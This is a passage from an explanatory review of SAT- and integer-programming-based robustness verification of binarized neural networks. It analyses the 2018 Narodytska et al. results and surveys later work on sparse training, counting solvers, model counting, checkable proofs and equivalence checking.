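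The difference between CEG and plain SAT is smaller. Over all nine rows, CEG solved 1,559 of the 1,800 cases and plain SAT solved 1,528. CEG solved more on MNIST-rot and MNIST-back-image, except for a tie on MNIST-back-image at ε = 1, but fewer on MNIST at every ε. The paper doesn't explain why. In *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks*, Narodytska says only that guiding the search improved performance "on some benchmarks".

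The mean times are hard to compare because they leave out unsolved images, so a method that solves only easy images can have a low mean. By mean time alone, ILP would be the fastest method on MNIST and MNIST-rot, even though it solved the fewest images. The same problem affects the paper's claim that CEG was faster than plain SAT on all three datasets. On MNIST-back-image with ε = 3, CEG's mean time was slightly higher than plain SAT's, but CEG also solved 12 more images, which may have been harder.

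A fairer comparison counts each unsolved image as 300 seconds, the least time it could have taken. On MNIST with ε = 1, this gives averages of about 73 seconds for CEG, 100 for plain SAT and 125 for ILP. CEG has the lowest average in all nine rows, even where it solved fewer images than plain SAT. So CEG was usually faster, but plain SAT solved some MNIST images within the limit that CEG couldn't.

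### How robust were the networks?

The paper gives the number of images proved robust only for MNIST-back-image. CEG's results on that dataset were:

| ε | Proved robust | Adversarial perturbation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

At ε = 1, the method shows fairly precisely how often the network is robust: on between 138 and 147 of 200 correctly labelled images, or about 70%. The network mislabels 30% of all images and isn't robust on any of those, so it is robust on closer to half of all images.

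The result is much less precise at ε = 3. CEG proved the network robust on 21 images and left 81 unsolved, so the network could be robust on anywhere from 21 to 102. At ε = 5, the range is 4 to 88. Proofs fell from 138 at ε = 1 to 21 at ε = 3, partly because the network was robust on fewer images and partly because many images became too hard to solve. CEG found 45 more adversarial perturbations at ε = 3 than at ε = 1, but the drop in robustness may still be smaller than the drop in proofs.

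Increasing ε makes adversarial perturbations more common, but when none exists, the solver has more possibilities to rule out. On MNIST and MNIST-rot, all three methods solved at least as many images at ε = 5 as at ε = 1. On MNIST-back-image, where robust images were common at ε = 1, all three methods solved far fewer at ε = 5.

Narodytska et al. found a perturbation that changed the label for most of the images they tested. The paper shows six examples, two from each dataset, and some of the altered images look identical to the originals. This is a good argument for exact verification, because a person looking at those images would have no reason to suspect them.

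According to the paper's introduction, the method settled the question "for up to 95% of considered images". That matches plain SAT's best result on MNIST, and CEG reached 99% on MNIST-rot. But on MNIST-back-image, no method solved more than 60% of the images at ε = 3 or ε = 5. The experiments used only one network per dataset, so they don't show how much the success rate would vary between networks trained the same way.

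### Limits on network size

Narodytska and colleagues call their networks "medium-sized". They were larger than the networks in the *Reluplex* study but still small for image recognition, and the images were simple. In her follow-up paper, Narodytska says the main lesson was that even a network of this size produces formulas that are hard for existing solvers. In her 2018 talk, she concluded that "Scalability remains the main issue".

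In a later talk, *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, Narodytska says SAT solvers can check properties only for networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters, and only for "robustness with a very small epsilon". The networks in the 2018 paper were just below that limit.

In 2020, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary BNNs with 623,000 weights, about three times as many as in the 2018 paper, on MNIST and two other image datasets. They couldn't solve any of the cases. Some attempts reached the time limit, but most ran out of memory. The solver had 100 seconds instead of 300, and some values of ε were larger. But more time wouldn't have helped in the cases that ran out of memory, because the researchers stopped writing a formula if doing so took more than 10 gigabytes.

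Jia and Rinard, also writing in 2020, say that earlier BNN verifiers scaled even worse than those for real-valued networks, and that this had prevented anyone from meaningfully measuring BNN robustness. The wide ranges on MNIST-back-image illustrate the problem.

### The untested properties

Narodytska and colleagues did not test universal robustness or equivalence. The abstract could suggest that they did, because it says they use the encoding and CEG to "verify various properties of these networks".

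The other two properties may not be feasible to check, despite the good results on single images. At the average formula size in these experiments, a universal robustness formula for 100 images would have around 140 million variables. An equivalence formula can't treat most pixels as constants, so for two networks of the size tested here, the first blocks alone would probably need tens of millions of variables.

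## How has later work built on the method or overtaken it?

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues in Munich posted their own translation of BNNs into SAT in October 2017, a month after the first draft by Narodytska and colleagues. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* treats the network as a digital circuit. Each neuron becomes a small circuit that compares the inputs with the weights, counts the matches and tests whether the count is high enough. Another circuit describes the unwanted behaviour and has a single output that should never turn on. Software for checking chip designs then turns the whole circuit into CNF.

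Their main addition was to share work between neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on 40 of their inputs, one circuit can count those 40 matches for both. When r neurons have the same weights on s inputs, sharing saves (r − 1)s input counts. Finding the best groups is a very hard problem, so the researchers used a quick greedy search. They call the two papers complementary because Narodytska and colleagues had concentrated on encoding each neuron efficiently.

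Cheng and colleagues tested a different kind of property, namely whether any input could make a network strongly favour two labels at once, such as "stop" and "priority road". Sharing halved most of the solving times. Their largest network had 3,000 hidden neurons, six times as many as the 2018 networks. The solver ran out of memory on this network without sharing, but took under ten minutes per question with it. However, all four answers for that network were counterexamples rather than proofs. On a network half the size, the only proof took 31 minutes without sharing and 41 minutes with it, and another question was still unanswered after 90 minutes.

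### Why the problem is hard

Cheng and colleagues also proved that verifying BNNs is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it. But a method that always found counterexamples quickly would also solve every SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows of one.

Goyal and Dutta (2026) give another proof in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. It builds a SAT formula directly out of neurons, with +1 as true and −1 as false.

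- **Not:** a weight of −1 turns x into ¬x.
- **Or:** a neuron computes sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2). The sum is −1 if all three inputs are false and at least 1 otherwise.
- **And:** a neuron computes sign(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)). The sum is 1 if all m clauses are true and at most −1 otherwise.

These neurons form a network that outputs +1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether the network can output +1 is therefore the same as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

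The difficulty also depends on what an attacker can do. Goyal and Dutta consider an attacker who covers a rectangle of the image. If the attacker can choose each covered pixel separately, the problem is still NP-complete. If the whole rectangle must have one colour, it becomes easy. As the colour changes, each first-layer neuron flips at most once, so 200 such neurons divide the colours into at most 201 ranges. The network's answer is constant within each range, so it's enough to test one colour from each. (With only 256 grey levels, one could simply try them all, but the argument also covers continuous colours.)

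NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. Much of the later progress came from training networks to make verification easy.

### Sparse networks

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues blamed the slow solving on the "exactly when" constraints and on dense weights. In an ordinary BNN, every neuron has a nonzero weight for every input, which makes the counters large.

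To shrink the counters, they let weights be −1, 0 or +1. During training, any weight close to zero becomes exactly zero, so that input no longer affects the neuron. For example, the three-input neuron with weights 1, −1, 1 needed a counter. If its weights became 1, 0, 0, it could copy its first input instead.

They also trained neurons to be stable, meaning that no permitted perturbation changes their output. A simple calculation gives the lowest and highest values each neuron's sum can reach. If both have the same sign, the neuron's output is constant and its "exactly when" constraint can be dropped. On average, about 40% of neurons became stable.

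The sparse versions of their 623,000-weight network kept between 32,000 and 41,000 nonzero weights. Accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4% on MNIST and rose on the other two datasets. The formulas were about 50 times smaller than in the 2018 paper, although the network had more neurons. The solver had failed on the ordinary network, but on the sparse versions it finished at least 95% of the checks within 100 seconds in all but one setting, with ε as high as 20. The researchers reported an overall speedup of 10 to 20 times over earlier work.

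A network that is easier to verify isn't necessarily more robust. In one MNIST comparison at ε = 5, the solver found adversarial perturbations for 13 of 100 images without the stability training and for 43 with it.

### A solver that counts

Jia and Rinard changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each neuron as a single constraint instead of writing it out in clauses. It counts the neuron's true and false literals as it assigns them, without extra variables for the count. Suppose a neuron outputs true when at least two of x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ are true. The solver sets the output to true once two of them are true, and to false once two are false. If the output is already true and one literal is false, the solver sets the other two to true.

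For training, Jia and Rinard started from the sparse networks of Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues and found that too few of the first layer's weights were zero. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer were. A convolutional layer applies the same filter across the image, so each nonzero weight in the filter appears in many constraints. Jia and Rinard gave every weight a separate on/off switch, which training adjusts independently of the weight's sign. This raised the share of zeros in the first layer to 91%, while the overall share and the accuracy hardly changed. The mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

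This wasn't enough for a larger network, so they added a training penalty for neurons with high thresholds. Checking whether a neuron's count reaches 3 is easier than checking whether it reaches 150. On MNIST, the average threshold fell from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 53.9% to 35.2%, although accuracy under attack rose from 15% to 25%.

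With these changes, Jia and Rinard produced the first exact robustness results for convolutional BNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares them with published results for real-valued networks of the same design. "Verified" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved it robust. The values of ε are fractions of the full pixel range.

| Dataset and ε | Network | BNN verified | Real-valued verified | BNN mean time (s) | Real-valued mean time (s) |
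|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.02 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 91.7% | 95.6% | 0.11 | 157 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 66.4% | 80.7% | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 77.6% | 59.6% | 0.12 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 26.1% | 45.9% | 0.03 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 30.5% | 41.4% | 0.18 | 366 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 18.9% | 20.3% | 0.03 | 61 |
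| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 22.6% | 19.8% | 0.18 | 422 |

The BNNs were between 338 and 2,441 times faster to verify than the real-valued networks, and none of their checks timed out. Their verified accuracy was lower in six of the eight comparisons, by 11 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, so Jia and Rinard are generous in describing it as comparable "in most cases". In the two comparisons where the BNNs led, the other verifier timed out on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images, enough to reverse the result if the real-valued networks were robust on those images.

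An ε of 0.3 is about 76 grey levels, compared with at most 5 in the 2018 paper. On MNIST this is less demanding than it sounds, because the networks first round each pixel to a multiple of 0.61. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and a black pixel raised by 0.3 is still rounded down to black, so much of the rounded image can't change. The proofs are still valid, since the rounding is part of the network.

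### How much came from the solver?

Someone verifying an existing network can use a better solver but can't retrain the network, so it matters how much of the speedup came from each change. Jia and Rinard tested the two changes separately on a small CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255. They built MiniSatCS on MiniSat, an ordinary solver, which used the same kind of counter as the 2018 paper. The table shows mean solving times in seconds over 40 images.

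| Training | MiniSat | MiniSatCS |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sparse training | 327 | 0.267 |
| Balanced sparsity | 3.98 | 0.003 |

The new solver made the checks more than 1,000 times faster here, and the new training made them 80 to 90 times faster. None of the 40 images was robust, so these speedups apply to finding counterexamples, not to proving robustness.

On the small MNIST network, training mattered more than the choice of solver. MiniSat needed 2.2 seconds on the network trained with balanced sparsity, while MiniSatCS needed 756 seconds on the network trained without it. On the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, MiniSatCS was 48 times faster than MiniSat after training with the threshold penalty. Without the penalty, MiniSatCS failed to finish within an hour on 65% of the images. The new solver therefore helps with existing networks, but achieving the times in the larger table also requires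 special training.

### Counting the failures

A network counts as "not robust" whether it fails on one permitted image or on half of them. To distinguish these cases, Baluta and colleagues used the Boolean encoding to estimate how many solutions the formula has, a technique called model counting. They applied it to robustness, trojans (hidden triggers that make a network give a label the attacker chose) and fairness.

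Listing every solution would take too long, so the counting program adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half. If 10 solutions are left after 20 constraints, the estimate is 10 × 2²⁰, or about 10 million. With the usual settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time.

The method was slow at first. According to Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues allowed 24 hours for a BNN with about 50,000 parameters, and many cases still went unsolved. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues solved about 80% of cases within ten minutes with their own sparse networks. For images with at least one adversarial perturbation at ε = 5, an average of 4% to 7% of the permitted inputs were adversarial on MNIST, and 16% to 17% on MNIST-back-image. These are percentages of the black and white pixel patterns produced when the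 networks binarize the image, not of all permitted greyscale images.

### Proofs that a program can check

When a SAT solver returns "unsatisfiable", it can record the clauses it learned, and a separate program can check that each one follows from what came before. The standard format for these proofs can't express a neuron constraint, so MiniSatCS can't produce them. Yang and colleagues extended the format. For the neuron above, if the output is false, at most one of x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ can be true, which gives the clause ¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₂. Their solver records the clause along with the neuron it came from, and the checker redoes the count. Yang and colleagues also proved that the checker is correct, down to its machine code.

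They tested this on 960 robustness questions from Baluta and colleagues, in which an attacker may flip a limited number of binary inputs. The network was robust in 125 of them. The new method produced checked proofs for 124 of these, compared with 77 for the best route through CNF. A third solver, which works with linear inequalities over true/false variables, solved 123, but its checker finished only 67 of the proofs in time. For counting, the new method gave checked results on 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for the CNF route.

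The new solver, which can write checkable proofs, was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS when proof-writing was turned off. Both solved all 960 questions.

### Better integer programs

In the 2018 experiments, the integer linear program (ILP) solved fewer images than SAT. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, attribute much of the difficulty to the ILP's big-M constraints. An integer-programming solver first lets the 0/1 variables take fractional values. This gives an upper limit on how far a wrong label's score could exceed the correct one's, and if the limit is zero or less, the network is robust. Big-M constraints make the limit far too high, so the solver has to split the problem into thousands of cases.

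Kim and Luedtke merged the separate searches for each wrong label into one, which cut the average time on their largest network from 2,852 seconds to 711. They also went through the network layer by layer, looking for neurons that no permitted perturbation could flip and pairs of neurons that could never take certain values together. Adding these facts to the merged program cut the average time over 445 MNIST problems from 211.7 seconds to 25.5 and raised the number solved within an hour from 376 to 431. The average number of cases fell from about 9,200 to 7.

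Most of these tests limited the total change across all pixels. Kim and Luedtke also tried the per-pixel limit from the 2018 paper on a network with 400 hidden neurons. On average, they proved robustness up to about 8 grey levels, compared with 5 for the older integer program. They compared only integer-programming methods, so their tests don't overturn the 2018 result in favour of SAT. However, that result came from comparing SAT with a weaker kind of integer program.

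### Equivalence after 2018

No published experiment appears to have checked whether two BNNs are equivalent. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) calls one earlier work on equivalence, limited to BNNs, "probably the only related work". That work is presumably the 2018 paper.

Research on equivalence has instead moved to other kinds of network. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues developed a method for comparing an original network with a compressed one. They also proved that the looser version of the problem, in which the outputs need only be close, is coNP-complete, so a disagreement is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists can be very hard. *CEG4N* (2022) compares a network with a version that stores its numbers less precisely. It can limit the comparison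 to a chosen set of inputs, avoiding the main difficulty with the 2018 formula, which covers every possible image.

Jia and Rinard ran the closest test on BNNs. They combined two networks into a system that rejects an image when the networks disagree, so an attack succeeds only if both give the same wrong label. The solver took an average of 0.003 seconds on the two-network formula, and attacks succeeded on 17.2% of MNIST images, compared with 22.4% for the better network alone. But the search covered only small changes to a given image, and the networks were trained to be easy to verify.

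### Verifiers for real-valued networks

The leading verifiers for real-valued networks now rely on bound propagation. They calculate a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer, and if the final ranges rule out a wrong label, the network is robust. Yang and colleagues say these tools handle much larger and more general networks than BNN solvers, most of which work only on "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of neurons.

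They also say that such tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in the field's annual competitions, and that no fully verified proof checker exists for them. It is less clear which approach is faster. Jia and Rinard took their results for real-valued networks from a 2019 study based on integer programming, so their speedups of hundreds or thousands of times don't apply to current bound-propagation tools.
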